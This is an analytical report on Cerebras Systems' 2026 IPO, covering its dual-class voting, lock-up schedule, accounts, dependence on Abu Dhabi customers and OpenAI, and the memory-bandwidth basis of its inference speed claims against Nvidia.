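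Class B shares also become Class A when their holders sell them, though some transfers, such as those for estate planning, are exempt. Holders can convert without selling, and many did so soon after the IPO. Class B shrank by about 54 million shares between the two counts in the table. About 11 million of those belonged to current and former staff, whose shares Cerebras had planned to convert at the IPO. Even so, Class A made up 41% of the shares in June but had only 3.4% of the votes. Because each Class B share has 20 times the votes of a Class A share, Class B keeps a majority of the votes as long as it makes up more than about 4.8% of the two classes combined.

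The extra votes have no fixed expiry date. How long they last depends on four founders: Andrew Feldman (chief executive), Sean Lie (chief technology officer), Jean-Philippe Fricker and Michael James. A founder's Class B shares convert if he dies or becomes incapacitated, or once he has been neither an employee nor a director for six months. All remaining Class B shares convert once no founder has held either role for six months, so one founder who stays on the board can preserve the structure for decades.

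The founders did not control Cerebras at the IPO, however. Feldman had 5.4% of the votes. The directors and executives together had 18.5% of the shares and 24.7% of the votes, including those held by venture capital funds that some directors run. Adding every investor with more than 5% of the company brings the total to 50.8% of the votes, but these investors had no agreement to vote together after the listing.

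Control may become more concentrated as outside investors sell. If Feldman kept all his Class B shares, the conversions up to June alone would have raised his voting power to about 7.4%. Cerebras also granted its founders awards of up to 9 million Class B shares, subject to market-based targets, which could add up to 180 million votes. Many other employees' awards moved to Class A.

### The case for and against unequal votes

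Supporters of unequal voting rights argue that these rights protect managers from shareholders who want quick results. Cerebras was still private during the difficult years that the founders' letter in the prospectus describes. The founders failed for a long time to make a wafer-scale chip work, and few customers wanted the first systems they delivered, in 2020. Impatient shareholders might have stopped the project, but Cerebras got through those years without being public, so its history does not show that it needs 20-vote shares now that it is.

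Cerebras says its takeover protections encourage a hostile bidder to negotiate with the board, which could lead to a better offer. Besides the share classes, these protections include electing only a third of the board each year and allowing shareholders to remove directors only for cause.

The same protections can also stop a takeover bid that most ordinary shareholders would accept. The prospectus also lists as a risk that Class B holders may have different interests from buyers of Class A shares. Some stock indices exclude or limit companies with unequal votes, so funds that track those indices may be unable to buy the shares. Several large institutions and firms that advise shareholders on voting also oppose such structures. These factors could lower the price of Class A shares.

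*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010), a study of US companies with two classes of shares, found that companies tended to be worth more when insiders owned more of the business, and less when insiders held more of the votes. This does not prove that the votes caused the lower values, since companies choose their own share structure. The finding is only a moderate warning for Cerebras, because the gap between insiders' ownership and their voting power was fairly small at the IPO. It would become more relevant if the founders' voting power kept growing while their ownership did not.

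Investors paid far more than the initial price range for shares with almost no influence, so weak voting rights were clearly not a serious obstacle to demand. It is impossible to tell from one sale how much more they would have paid for equal votes.

### Use of the proceeds

Cerebras, rather than existing shareholders, sold all the shares in the IPO. The company expected to keep $5.41 billion after fees and costs, or $6.22 billion if the banks used their option to buy extra shares, which they did.

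Cerebras made few commitments about how it would spend the proceeds. It listed working capital, operating expenses and equipment as likely uses, and acquisitions as a possible one, but kept broad discretion over the rest. It did not need the money to survive, as it had $1.7 billion in unrestricted cash and $0.5 billion in investments at the end of March and expected its existing funds to last for at least another year. Buyers were funding an expansion whose form the managers would decide.

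The only use of the IPO proceeds with a specific sum was $416.1 million for employees' taxes. Cerebras had promised staff shares that they would receive only if they stayed long enough and the company went public or was sold. The IPO met the second condition for about 4.8 million shares, on which employees then owed tax. Cerebras held back about 2.25 million of those shares and used cash from the IPO to pay the employees' tax. Employees therefore did not have to cover the tax by selling shares on the market, which would have added to supply in the first days of trading. The cost rose with the offer price, and would have been about $270 million at $120, the middle of the first range.

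### Reserved and extra shares

Cerebras asked the banks to reserve up to 1.5 million shares, 5% of the basic offering, for long-serving employees and people chosen by its managers, potentially including business partners, friends and relatives. Recipients paid the same $185 as other IPO investors, and most faced no restriction on selling. Anyone who sold at the first market price of $350 made $165 a share, or up to $248 million across the whole reserve. Such a programme can reward loyal staff, but it also lets managers do valuable favours for people whose business the company wants. It left fewer shares for other investors, which makes the IPO a slightly less open test of demand.

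The banks also had an over-allotment option, a right to buy another 4.5 million shares from Cerebras within 30 days at the offer price less their fee. Such an option lets banks sell more shares at the start than they have bought. If the market price then falls below the offer price, they can buy the missing shares on the market, which supports the price. If the market price rises, they use the option to avoid buying those shares at a loss. The banks used the option in full, and Cerebras announced on 15 May that it had sold 34.5 million shares. The extra shares raised the total from the $5.55 billion on the cover of the prospectus to $6.38 billion.

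### When early holders could sell

Cerebras released existing holders' shares for sale in stages. Most IPOs bar existing holders from selling for 180 days, which Cerebras' *Investor FAQs* call the standard period, and then lift all the restrictions on one day, so the market may have to absorb a great many shares at once. Cerebras' last restrictions would end 180 days after the prospectus, on 9 November 2026, or two trading days after the third-quarter results if that came sooner.

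| Date in 2026 | Maximum released | Holders |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 2.5 million | Employees other than executives |
| 15 May, if the first day's close was more than 33% above the offer price | 2.5 million | Employees other than executives |
| Second trading day after first-quarter results (25 June) | 27.7 million | Directors, executives and outside investors |
| Second trading day after second-quarter results (14 August) | 36.4 million | All groups |
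| 19 August, 2 September, 16 September | 14.6 million each time | All groups |
| 30 September, 14 October, 28 October | 19.4 million each time | All groups |
| 9 November at the latest | All remaining shares | All groups |

The release of employees' 2.5 million shares on 15 May required the stock to close above $246.05 the day before. It easily did, closing almost 70% above the offer price. Otherwise employees would have waited until June. The two dates that depended on results follow from Cerebras's announcements on 23 June (Cerebras, 2026) and 12 August (Cerebras, 2026).

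Up to 171.1 million shares could become available before the final date, about five times as many as Cerebras sold in the IPO. The June release alone could increase the number of freely tradable shares by about 70%, from 39.5 million. Until then, the market price came from trading in a fairly small number of shares, so prices in May and early June are weaker evidence than autumn prices of what investors thought the whole company was worth.

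Fewer shares may have reached the market than the schedule allowed, because holders did not have to sell. US securities law also generally limits what each director, executive or other insider can sell in any three months to 1% of the Class A shares or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is larger.

Some shares could also reach the market earlier than the table shows. Employees could sell shares to pay tax on newly received stock, and Cerebras expected these sales to total about 0.6 million shares over the summer. Option holders could sell shares to cover the cost of exercising their options, about 21.5 million of which were exercisable at the end of April. Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and Barclays could waive the restrictions at any time. Holders of 71.4% of the shares and share rights had signed agreements with the banks. The rest were bound by older agreements with Cerebras, some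 of which did not clearly forbid hedging, meaning trades that would make money if the share price fell.

Earnings Whispers' *CBRS Cerebras Systems, Inc* (2026) listed 11 November as the expected date of the third-quarter results. On that timetable, the 180-day limit came first, so the last holders could sell from 9 November, two days before the results.

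## The accounts, the customers and the OpenAI contract

For 2025, Cerebras reported an operating loss of $145.9 million but a net profit of $237.8 million, so journalists could call it either loss-making or profitable. Two related customers in Abu Dhabi provided 86% of its revenue that year. Most of its contracted revenue for later years was due to come from OpenAI, which had also lent it $1 billion and held a right to a large block of its shares. Investors who bought at the offer price of $185 a share were paying mainly for that future revenue, so the price measures confidence in OpenAI as well as demand for AI hardware.

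### One year, several results

Cerebras's revenue grew 76% in 2025, to $510.0 million, with 70% coming from machines and 30% from cloud computing and other services. The company made a gross profit of $199.1 million but spent $344.9 million on research, marketing and administration. The table, from its final prospectus, starts with the resulting operating loss and ends with an adjusted loss that the company uses for planning. Some sums are slightly off because of rounding.

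| Millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | −101.4 | −145.9 |
| Forward contract | −401.3 | +363.3 |
| Interest and other income | +23.0 | +27.4 |
| Tax | −1.9 | −7.1 |
| **Net income or loss** | **−481.6** | **+237.8** |
| Remove the forward contract | +401.3 | −363.3 |
| Remove share-based pay | +58.6 | +49.8 |
| **Adjusted loss** | **−21.8** | **−75.7** |

The forward contract was an agreement to sell shares later at a fixed price. In May 2024 investors agreed to buy a new series of Cerebras preferred shares at $14.66 each. By September they had bought 5.8 million shares for $85 million, and a commitment to buy more remained open. Cerebras had to treat its side of that commitment as a liability and revalue it regularly. If a company has promised to sell a share for $14.66 and the share's value rises to $25, the promise costs the existing owners about $10, which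 the company records as a loss.

As Cerebras's estimated value rose in 2024, these losses reached $401.3 million. The first share purchases settled $37.9 million of the liability, leaving $363.3 million at the end of the year. On 15 April 2025 the investors' commitment expired with the remaining shares unbought. Cerebras no longer owed anyone cheap shares, so it removed the liability and recorded a non-cash gain of $363.3 million. The gain cancelled most of the previous year's loss on the same contract and accounts for all of the 2025 profit. Cerebras had net income of $309.5 million in the second quarter and lost between $22 million and $26 million in each of the other three.

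In *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, an analysis for Futurum, Burke (2026) ties the liability to G42 and calls the profit an accounting artifact. That description is fair, but the expiry did benefit existing shareholders, who avoided selling stock at $14.66 only a few months before new investors paid $36.23.

Leaving out share-based pay is more debatable. Such pay uses no cash, but it gives employees part of the company at other shareholders' expense. Removing only the forward contract gives a 2025 loss of $125.5 million. Leaving out share-based pay also reverses the trend in the operating loss, which fell from 35% of revenue in 2024 to 29% in 2025 with that pay included but rose from 15% to 19% without it.

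A third profit figure, $87.9 million, is the net income attributed to common shareholders. The other $150.0 million was allocated on paper to preferred shareholders, who had a right to share in profits. This split mattered little to new buyers because all the preferred shares converted to Class B shares before the IPO.

Cerebras's 2025 accounts also included almost no expense for staff shares that depended on a listing, because the company did not yet consider one probable. It expected the IPO to trigger $370.9 million of this expense in the second quarter of 2026, so the 2025 accounts would have led readers to underestimate its staff costs.

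### Cash, margins and controls

Cerebras's operations used $10.0 million in cash in 2025, after bringing in $452.0 million in 2024. The 2024 figure was high because customers' advance payments exceeded deliveries by $640.3 million. In 2025 Cerebras delivered on $285.9 million of those deposits, so it had already received the cash for part of that year's revenue in 2024. It also spent $382.7 million on property and equipment in 2025, mostly systems for its own cloud, up from $23.4 million in 2024.

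The cloud business became less profitable as it grew. Subtracting direct costs from revenue gives a gross margin on cloud and other services of 61% in 2024 and 30% in 2025, while the margin on machines rose from 35% to 43%. Cerebras attributed the lower overall margin mainly to data centre costs for its inference service. The cloud margin matters more because the company expected the OpenAI contract to shift its revenue towards the cloud. It warned that its overall margin would be "significantly lower" in the near term and that gross profit in dollars would also fall.

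Cerebras also disclosed material weaknesses in its financial controls, meaning flaws serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go undetected. KPMG, which replaced BDO as auditor in 2025, gave the 2025 accounts a clean opinion, as BDO had for the 2024 accounts. Neither firm audited the controls, and Cerebras planned to use an exemption that temporarily spares newly listed companies such an audit.

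The weaknesses matter because much of the revenue Cerebras reports in future would depend on judgements, such as how to value shares given to customers and how to divide one contract price among machines, services and support. They do not show that any published figure is wrong.

### Two customers in Abu Dhabi

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi bought 62% of what Cerebras sold in 2025. G42, whose stake had delayed the first IPO attempt, bought 24%. The dollar amounts below are calculated from the percentages that Cerebras gives.

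| Customer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 85%, about $247 million | 24%, about $122 million |
| MBZUAI | under 10% | 62%, about $316 million |
| All others | at most 15%, or $44 million | 14%, about $71 million |

Cerebras reports that G42 and MBZUAI are related parties, which under US accounting rules means that one controls or can significantly influence the other, or that a third party has such power over both. It also describes both as partners in the AI strategy of the United Arab Emirates. A change in that country's policy, or in US export rules, could therefore halt purchases by both at once. G42's smaller share of revenue in 2025 looks like diversification only if MBZUAI counts as an independent customer. Together, the two made up 86% of revenue, slightly more than G42 alone a year earlier.

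Burke adds that revenue billed in the United States fell by 34%, from $282.7 million to $187.6 million. The fall mostly reflects smaller purchases by G42, so it does not show that Cerebras was losing ground at home. In 2024 Cerebras billed only $7.6 million in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, so it must have billed nearly all of G42's $247 million in the United States. Customers other than the two in Abu Dhabi spent at least 60% more in 2025 than in 2024. That is healthy growth, but their $71 million is small for a company that sold shares at a value of about $40 billion.

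Unpaid invoices were even more concentrated. MBZUAI owed 77.9% of the total at the end of 2025, and G42 had owed 91.0% a year earlier. But the amounts were small enough that the greater danger was that the two customers would stop ordering. All customers together owed $50.4 million at the end of 2025, so MBZUAI's share was about $39 million, roughly an eighth of what it had bought that year. Cerebras held $354.5 million in customers' advance payments, seven times the total it was owed.

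Cerebras also gave G42 warrants to buy Class N shares at one cent each, for 1,857,516 shares in December 2025 and another 1,655,975 in April 2026. G42 exercised both in full before the IPO. At the offer price the shares were worth $650 million, compared with about $369 million in revenue from G42 over the previous two years. The warrants were worth less when Cerebras granted them, but they were still a large benefit to a customer whose purchases had halved.

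### What OpenAI agreed to buy

Cerebras and OpenAI signed their agreement in December 2025 and announced it on 14 January 2026. It covered 750 megawatts of computing capacity, measured by the electricity the machines draw. The companies disclosed no price at first, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who put it above $10 billion. The news site Claw Times (2026), citing CNBC, reported that a value of more than $20 billion became public on 16 April, the day before the filing. The capacity was still 750 megawatts, so the first estimate may have been low, or the companies may have revised the terms. At $20 billion, OpenAI would pay about $27 million per megawatt over the life of the contract.

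Cerebras must deliver the capacity in stages from 2026 to 2028. Claw Times reports a schedule of 250 megawatts a year. OpenAI must pay for each stage for three or four years after delivery, whether or not it uses the machines, and can extend that to five years. It also reimburses certain data centre costs. Until the end of 2030, OpenAI can buy another 1.25 gigawatts, for a total of 2 gigawatts, but only the first 750 megawatts are binding on both sides.

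At the end of 2025, Cerebras had $24.6 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, a large part of it from OpenAI. It expected to record about 15% of this, or $3.7 billion, in 2026 and 2027 together, which alone would bring average annual revenue to more than three times the 2025 figure. It expected to record another 43%, or $10.6 billion, in 2028 and 2029, and the rest later.

Cerebras must supply the capacity by set dates, across a specified number of data centres that each meet a minimum size. If it misses the dates or its service fails too often, OpenAI can end part or all of the agreement. Cerebras may also owe credits or refunds for poor service.

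Cerebras had made these promises without matching promises from its own suppliers. It bought most components and manufacturing through individual purchase orders, with no guaranteed volume. Burke points out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes all the processors and was converting some of the necessary production lines to a newer process for Nvidia. Cerebras also relied on outside developers for data centres. It had already had disputes with some of them, and some late openings had cost it money.

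The leases also last longer than OpenAI's commitment. In March 2026 Cerebras signed a ten-year lease for a data centre in Canada, at a total of about $2.2 billion. If OpenAI left after three or four years, Cerebras would have to find other customers for the space or keep paying for it while it was empty.

OpenAI lent Cerebras $1.0 billion in January 2026 at 6% interest to pay for engineering, manufacturing and data centres. Cerebras will repay the loan over three years, starting once it has delivered all of the first 250 megawatts, and must finish by the end of 2032. It can repay in cash or in computing capacity, and OpenAI waives the interest on whatever it repays in capacity. If Cerebras repays entirely in capacity, the loan would in effect be an advance payment, and about $1 billion of the contract's value would bring in no new cash later.

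The terms are harsher if Cerebras fails to meet its obligations. If the agreement ends for any reason except a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the whole loan balance immediately, and OpenAI can take control of the account that holds the money. Cerebras could lose its largest customer and $1 billion in cash at the same time if it missed deadlines. That could have crippled the company before the IPO, but with more than $6 billion of new cash, it could have repaid the loan and continued.

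The agreement bars Cerebras from selling certain products and services to certain named competitors of OpenAI. Cerebras warned investors that such restrictions could prevent it from doing business with leading technology companies. The contract therefore limits the usual remedy for dependence on one AI developer, which is selling to its rivals.

### A warrant for 33 million shares

Cerebras also gave OpenAI a warrant to buy 33,445,026 Class N shares at $0.00001 each, or about $334 in total. The shares were worth about $6.2 billion at the offer price, but OpenAI has to earn them in stages, which Cerebras sets out as follows.

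| Condition | Shares | Value at $185 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras receives the loan (met in January 2026) | 4,459,337 | $0.8 billion |
| Cerebras's market value exceeds $40 billion, using a 30-day average share price, or OpenAI makes certain payments, whichever comes first | 5,574,171 | $1.0 billion |
| Cerebras delivers capacity, in stages, up to the full 2 gigawatts | 23,411,518 | $4.3 billion |

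OpenAI earned the first group by making the loan. Those shares were worth about $400 million at the $89 each that investors paid around the same time, a generous return on a $1 billion loan that also paid 6% interest. The second group required a share price of only about $180, so OpenAI would earn it if the shares stayed near their offer price for 30 days.

OpenAI earns the third group of shares by taking delivery of capacity, and can earn all of them only if it also buys the optional capacity. Assuming these shares vest in proportion to capacity, the binding 750 megawatts would earn OpenAI about 8.8 million of them. With the first two groups, that makes 18.8 million shares, worth $3.5 billion at the offer price. That is a discount of about 17% on a $20 billion contract, which the other shareholders bear through a smaller stake in the company.

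Accounting rules treat such a warrant as a price cut. Suppose a customer pays $100 for computing and receives $10 worth of the supplier's shares. The supplier collects $100 in cash but reports revenue of $90. If the computing cost $60 to provide, the gross margin drops from 40% to 33%.

Reimbursed data centre costs raise revenue without raising profit. If the same customer also repays $30 of rent, the supplier adds $30 to both revenue and costs. Revenue becomes $120 and costs become $90, so the margin falls to 25%. The OpenAI contract includes both warrants and reimbursed costs. The warrants lower Cerebras's reported growth and the reimbursements raise it, so neither revenue nor margin will be easy to compare with 2025.

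At the end of 2025, Cerebras had recorded $152.4 million for customer warrants, which it would subtract from revenue as the customers bought. It classed $60.9 million of this as current, which normally means it expected to subtract that amount within a year. The $152.4 million most likely relates to G42's first warrant, the only customer warrant that had vested by then, and works out at about $82 a share. US rules generally fix the value of such a warrant on the day the supplier grants it. If Cerebras valued OpenAI's warrant at a similar price per share, the deductions would total about $2.7 billion for the full 2 gigawatts. That is less than half of what the warrant's shares were worth at the IPO, so the deductions would understate the warrant's cost to other shareholders.

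### Amazon's smaller agreement

In March 2026 Cerebras signed a term sheet, an outline of a deal, with Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS would be the first of the very large cloud companies to install Cerebras machines in its own data centres. According to Burke, AWS plans to use its own Trainium3 chips to read each user's prompt and Cerebras machines to generate the reply.

Cerebras's term sheet with AWS was binding on price, exclusivity, minimum capacity, a multi-year initial lease and a warrant. The two companies still had to negotiate the full contracts, and Cerebras warned that those talks could fail. The first installation also depended on technical milestones. The AWS deal was therefore much less certain than the OpenAI contract at the time of the IPO.

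The AWS deal also cost shareholders less than the OpenAI one. The AWS warrant covers up to 2,696,678 Class N shares at $100 each, above the $89 of the latest private round. At the offer price AWS stood to gain $85 a share, or $229 million in all, but it can earn most of that only by buying far more than the initial lease covers. Cerebras evidently did not need to offer every large customer nearly free shares. OpenAI may have obtained them because its much larger commitment and its loan gave it more bargaining power.

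### Doubts in April and the replies to them

Burke, who leads Futurum's semiconductor research, published his analysis five days after the filing. He called Cerebras "functionally a captive hardware supplier to a specific sovereign AI initiative", meaning the UAE's national AI programme. He also questioned the price. The $23 billion valuation from February was about 45 times 2025 revenue, while Nvidia, which was highly profitable, traded at 20 to 25 times its own. At the eventual offer price, Cerebras's multiple was about 80, even without counting promised shares. (Futurum discloses that it works for many technology companies, including some of those in the article.)

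His main concern was whether Cerebras could deliver, because it had mostly sold machines that customers ran on their own premises and now had to operate data centres on a scale it had never attempted. He described contracted revenue as promises that depend on flawless delivery. This objection is stronger than the one about Abu Dhabi, because the OpenAI contract would reduce Cerebras's dependence on Abu Dhabi only if the company delivered on time.

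The company's answers were mostly about demand. Feldman asked at an event, "How big is the market for slow search?", meaning that people would abandon slow AI as they had abandoned slow search engines. He also told The Wall Street Journal that Nvidia had wanted to keep OpenAI's fast inference business and "we took that from them". His co-founder Sean Lie argued that AI coding tools had made speed far more important, because they work through many steps and the delays add up. OpenAI's order supports these reasons to expect demand, but they don't show whether Cerebras could build and run 750 megawatts on schedule.

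Cerebras also told investors that its ten largest customers of 2025 together increased their spending by about 80% within a year of their first purchase. Because two customers provided 86% of revenue, the combined figure is weak evidence about the other eight.

Burke himself gave the best argument for a high price. OpenAI uses Cerebras machines for Codex-Spark, a fast coding tool. He estimated that if the tool spread as quickly as ChatGPT did, it could use all 750 megawatts within 18 to 24 months, and OpenAI would then want the optional capacity too. However, few products have spread as fast as ChatGPT.

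Supporters could also reply that past revenue is the wrong measure for a company about to grow so much. Sacra's *Cerebras*, a research firm's profile of the company, reports that Morgan Stanley projected revenue of $8 billion in 2028, mainly from OpenAI. The offer price valued Cerebras at only about five times that figure. But Morgan Stanley was a lead underwriter, and the contracts Cerebras held at the end of 2025 imply average revenue of only $5.3 billion a year for 2028 and 2029. The contract total leaves out most reimbursed data centre costs, which could fill part of the gap but would add no profit. The rest would have to come from new sales or faster deliveries.

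### Customers who finance their suppliers

Critics call deals like the OpenAI contract, in which AI companies finance one another, circular and worry that they make demand look stronger than it is. OpenAI lent Cerebras money to build computers that OpenAI would rent, and received Cerebras shares in return. The owner of the Canadian data centre bought $15 million of Cerebras shares when the two signed their lease. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, which OpenAI earns partly by buying AMD's chips.

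Cerebras borrowed from OpenAI, its customer, and the loan does not count as revenue, so it cannot inflate sales. The usual warning concerns suppliers that lend to their customers. In the late 1990s, makers of telephone equipment lent customers the money to buy their products, which increased reported sales but led to heavy losses when those customers failed. Customers in other industries also pay in advance when a small supplier cannot afford to build the capacity they need. OpenAI had put $1 billion of its own money at risk, which is some evidence that it really wanted the machines.

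The warrant is harder to defend. The first two groups of shares were worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price, roughly half the revenue that Cerebras expected from its existing contracts in 2026 and 2027. Once those shares vested and were free of sale restrictions, OpenAI could sell them and use the money to pay Cerebras. Investors who bought Cerebras shares because of OpenAI's orders would then be paying for some of those orders. The agreement does not require OpenAI to do this, but OpenAI can demand that Cerebras register the shares for resale. Bad news about OpenAI would also lower Cerebras's share price, so the shares would raise less money when OpenAI most needed it.

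OpenAI's ability to pay is a larger uncertainty than the source of its first payments. Its $20 billion commitment to Cerebras is about 3% of the more than $600 billion in five-year computing commitments that reportedly worried its chief financial officer. OpenAI could probably afford Cerebras if it had no other large suppliers. If money ran short, it would have to choose which suppliers to pay in full, and Cerebras would be competing with much larger companies. With its own listing postponed to 2027, OpenAI had to pay its bills in late 2026 from revenue and private funding.

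If OpenAI stopped paying, that breach alone would not oblige Cerebras to repay the loan immediately. Cerebras would still have its leases and many machines built for one customer. It could rent the machines to others, at a price that would depend on how scarce computing was by then.

Sacra puts Cerebras's revenue from cloud and other services at $126 million in the second quarter of 2026, nearly four times the figure a year earlier. But existing contracts imply a much larger $5.3 billion a year in 2028 and 2029, so OpenAI's payments in 2026 are weak evidence that it can afford the contract at full size.

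## Measured speed against Nvidia's chips

Speed was the main reason Cerebras gave investors to expect more customers like OpenAI. In its final prospectus, Cerebras described its inference service as "up to 15 times faster" than leading systems that use GPUs such as Nvidia's. Published figures support a large lead in how quickly one user gets an answer, but they contain much less information about what the answer costs to produce. By October 2026, OpenAI also had a fast mode that ran on Nvidia chips.

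### Why memory sets the pace

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. To produce a token, the processor needs the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. A GPU keeps nearly all of them in memory chips beside the processor and reads them again for every token. The processor can calculate faster than the memory can supply the weights, so it spends much of its time waiting. The speed of this step, known as decode, depends more on memory bandwidth (how much data the chip can read per second) than on computing power, as Faisal explains in *Nvidia and Cerebras Team Up to Split AI Inference in Two* (2026).

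Prefill, the step of reading the user's prompt, is different because the whole prompt is available from the start. The processor can read each weight once and apply it to many tokens, so prefill depends mostly on computing power, which GPUs have in abundance.

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, fills 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 package, which joins two chips, has about 180 gigabytes of memory and reads it at about 8 terabytes a second. Generating each token requires reading all the weights, which takes 17.5 milliseconds, so a single user can get at most 57 tokens a second from one package, however fast it calculates.

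That is faster than anyone reads, but much AI output now goes to programs instead of people. A coding agent that writes 20,000 tokens while it plans, edits and tests would need almost six minutes at 57 tokens a second and 20 seconds at 1,000.

### What a whole wafer changes

Cerebras keeps the weights in SRAM, which is memory on the processor itself. SRAM is faster than the memory beside a GPU, but it costs more and takes up more space. GPUs also have a little SRAM. By Cerebras's own ratio, a B200 package has about 176 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of what the example model needs. A whole Cerebras wafer holds 44 gigabytes. Its 900,000 cores can read that memory at a combined 21 petabytes (21,000 terabytes) a second, because each core reads its own small share from right next to it.

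Ordinary wafers have strips between the chips where a saw cuts them apart. On a Cerebras wafer, wires cross those strips and join what would otherwise be separate chips into one grid, in which cores pass data to their neighbours. The prospectus gives the grid's total capacity as 214 petabits a second, or about 27 petabytes a second.

Every wafer has defects. Makers of ordinary chips discard the bad ones, but Cerebras cannot discard a whole wafer for each flaw. It adds spare cores and connections, switches off the faulty parts and routes data around them. A core and its memory occupy about 0.05 square millimetres, so one flaw disables very little of the wafer. *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), credits this redundancy with solving the problem of getting enough usable wafers.

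The main weakness is memory capacity. The example model has 140 gigabytes of weights and needs at least four wafers, since three hold only 132 gigabytes. Each wafer can store a quarter of the model's layers and pass its results to the next. Those results come to about 16 kilobytes per token for a typical model of this size, so the link between wafers doesn't need much bandwidth. According to 虎嗅网, it carries about 150 gigabytes a second, less than a sixth of what one Nvidia GPU can exchange with others. Loading all the weights over such a link would take most of a second per token, so the wafers have to hold the entire model all the time.

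### From 2,625 times to 15 times

Cerebras also states in the prospectus that its wafer has 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of a B200 package. The arithmetic is right, since 21,000 terabytes per second divided by 8 terabytes per second is 2,625, but the wafer has about 29 times as much silicon. For the same area of silicon, the wafer has about 91 times the bandwidth.

If bandwidth were the only limit, the four wafers could give one user 150,000 tokens a second. Using four wafers does not multiply the speed, because each token must pass through them in turn. Cerebras has measured 2,100 tokens a second on Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model of this size, according to Briefly's *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*, which excerpts an Ars Technica article. That is 1.4% of the theoretical limit.

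The gap is so large because reading the weights is no longer the bottleneck. At 2,100 tokens a second, each token takes 476 microseconds, and one pass through the weights would take only 7 of those. Most of the rest is spent calculating, moving results between cores and wafers, and waiting for one layer to finish before the next can start, none of which is shortened by more memory bandwidth.

Suppose a GPU system spends 14 of every 15 microseconds reading weights. A chip that read them instantly but did everything else at the same pace would be 15 times as fast. Increasing a chip's bandwidth from 2,625 times the GPU system's to a million times would therefore make almost no difference.

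GPU operators can also exceed the limit of 57 tokens in several ways. Splitting a model across eight packages that all read at once raises the limit to about 457, and using 8 bits per weight instead of 16 doubles it. A small helper model can guess several tokens ahead for the main model to check in one pass. Many recent models also use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Cerebras compares itself with "leading" GPU systems, which probably use several of these methods.

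The prospectus's "up to 15 times" is a best case. Burke reports that Feldman has claimed up to 25 times for decode. The lower figure is more trustworthy because companies are legally liable for what they put in a prospectus.

### Published speeds

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, tests services through the same interfaces that customers use. The prospectus cites the firm to support the claim that Cerebras has the fastest inference platform on the market. The firm's most useful test here is from May 2025, when it measured Llama 4 Maverick, another Meta model, on both companies' hardware. Cerebras reached 2,522 tokens a second, compared with 1,038 for a server with eight Nvidia B200 packages.

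Cerebras was about 2.4 times as fast as Nvidia on Maverick. The gap was this small partly because Maverick uses only 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token, so a GPU has far less data to read from memory. Nvidia had also tuned its software for the model and used a helper model to predict upcoming tokens. A buyer without Nvidia's engineers might have seen a wider gap.

Most figures for 2026 come from the companies themselves. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) describes GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which runs on Cerebras machines, as OpenAI's first production model on non-Nvidia hardware. In August, Cerebras announced that it was also running GPT-5.6 Sol, in a new OpenAI service tier called Ultrafast.

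| Date | Model and hardware | Tokens a second | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick on Cerebras | 2,522 | Artificial Analysis |
| May 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick on eight B200 packages | 1,038 | Artificial Analysis |
| By February 2026 | gpt-oss-120B on Cerebras | 3,000 | Cerebras, via Briefly |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras | over 1,000 | Edwards |
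| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, standard and fast modes | 68 and about 170 | Edwards |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast on Cerebras | up to 750 | Cerebras |

Cerebras (2026) also described Sol Ultrafast as up to 14 times faster than OpenAI's Standard mode for the same model, which implies about 54 tokens a second for Standard. Some of the difference probably comes from OpenAI's settings rather than the chips, because a standard service usually handles many users at once to keep costs down.

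Er (2026) reports in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, a post on Cerebras's website, that Sol Ultrafast runs 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Fable 5 and five times as fast as Opus 4.8 in its fast mode. The speeds for the Anthropic models come from Artificial Analysis, an outside firm, and the ratios imply they are about 68 and 150 tokens a second. The comparison can help a customer choose between services, but it does not isolate the effect of the chip, because it sets Cerebras's own figure for its top speed against measurements of different models, whose sizes are not public.

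Speeds on Cerebras fell from 3,000 to 750 tokens a second as OpenAI moved more demanding models onto the machines. The later figures matter more commercially. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Debuts First Model Using Chips From Nvidia Rival Cerebras* (2026) described Codex-Spark as a less powerful version of OpenAI's coding model, whereas Cerebras called GPT-5.6 Sol OpenAI's most capable model. IPO investors had only the February evidence, so they did not yet know whether the wafers could run a leading model at high speed.

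### Cost, crowds and long inputs

These speeds were reported without the number of machines used, so outsiders cannot work out the cost per token. That cost depends on total output across all users, so a machine that is fast for each user can still be expensive. For example, two hypothetical machines might each cost $100 an hour to run, with one serving 10 users at 1,000 tokens a second each and the other serving 500 users at 50 tokens a second each. The first would produce a million tokens for $2.78 and the second for $1.11, although the second machine's users would each wait 20 times as long for the same number of tokens.

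GPUs can serve many people at once efficiently because they can read a weight once and use it for many users' tokens. The limit of 57 tokens a second applies to each user, and total output across users can be many times higher. Cerebras can also keep several wafers busy with different users' tokens, but single-user tests do not measure how well that works.

Long inputs take up memory because a model stores data on every earlier token in a key-value cache. For Llama 3.1 70B, a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 33 gigabytes of cache. Four Cerebras wafers have 36 gigabytes left after storing the weights, enough for one such conversation. A server with eight Nvidia B200 packages can hold the weights and about 39 such conversations. Cerebras would need about 33 wafers to match that server's memory. It can reduce the memory needed on the wafers by using fewer bits per value or moving idle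 conversations elsewhere, but a speed test with a short prompt would not show the drawbacks.

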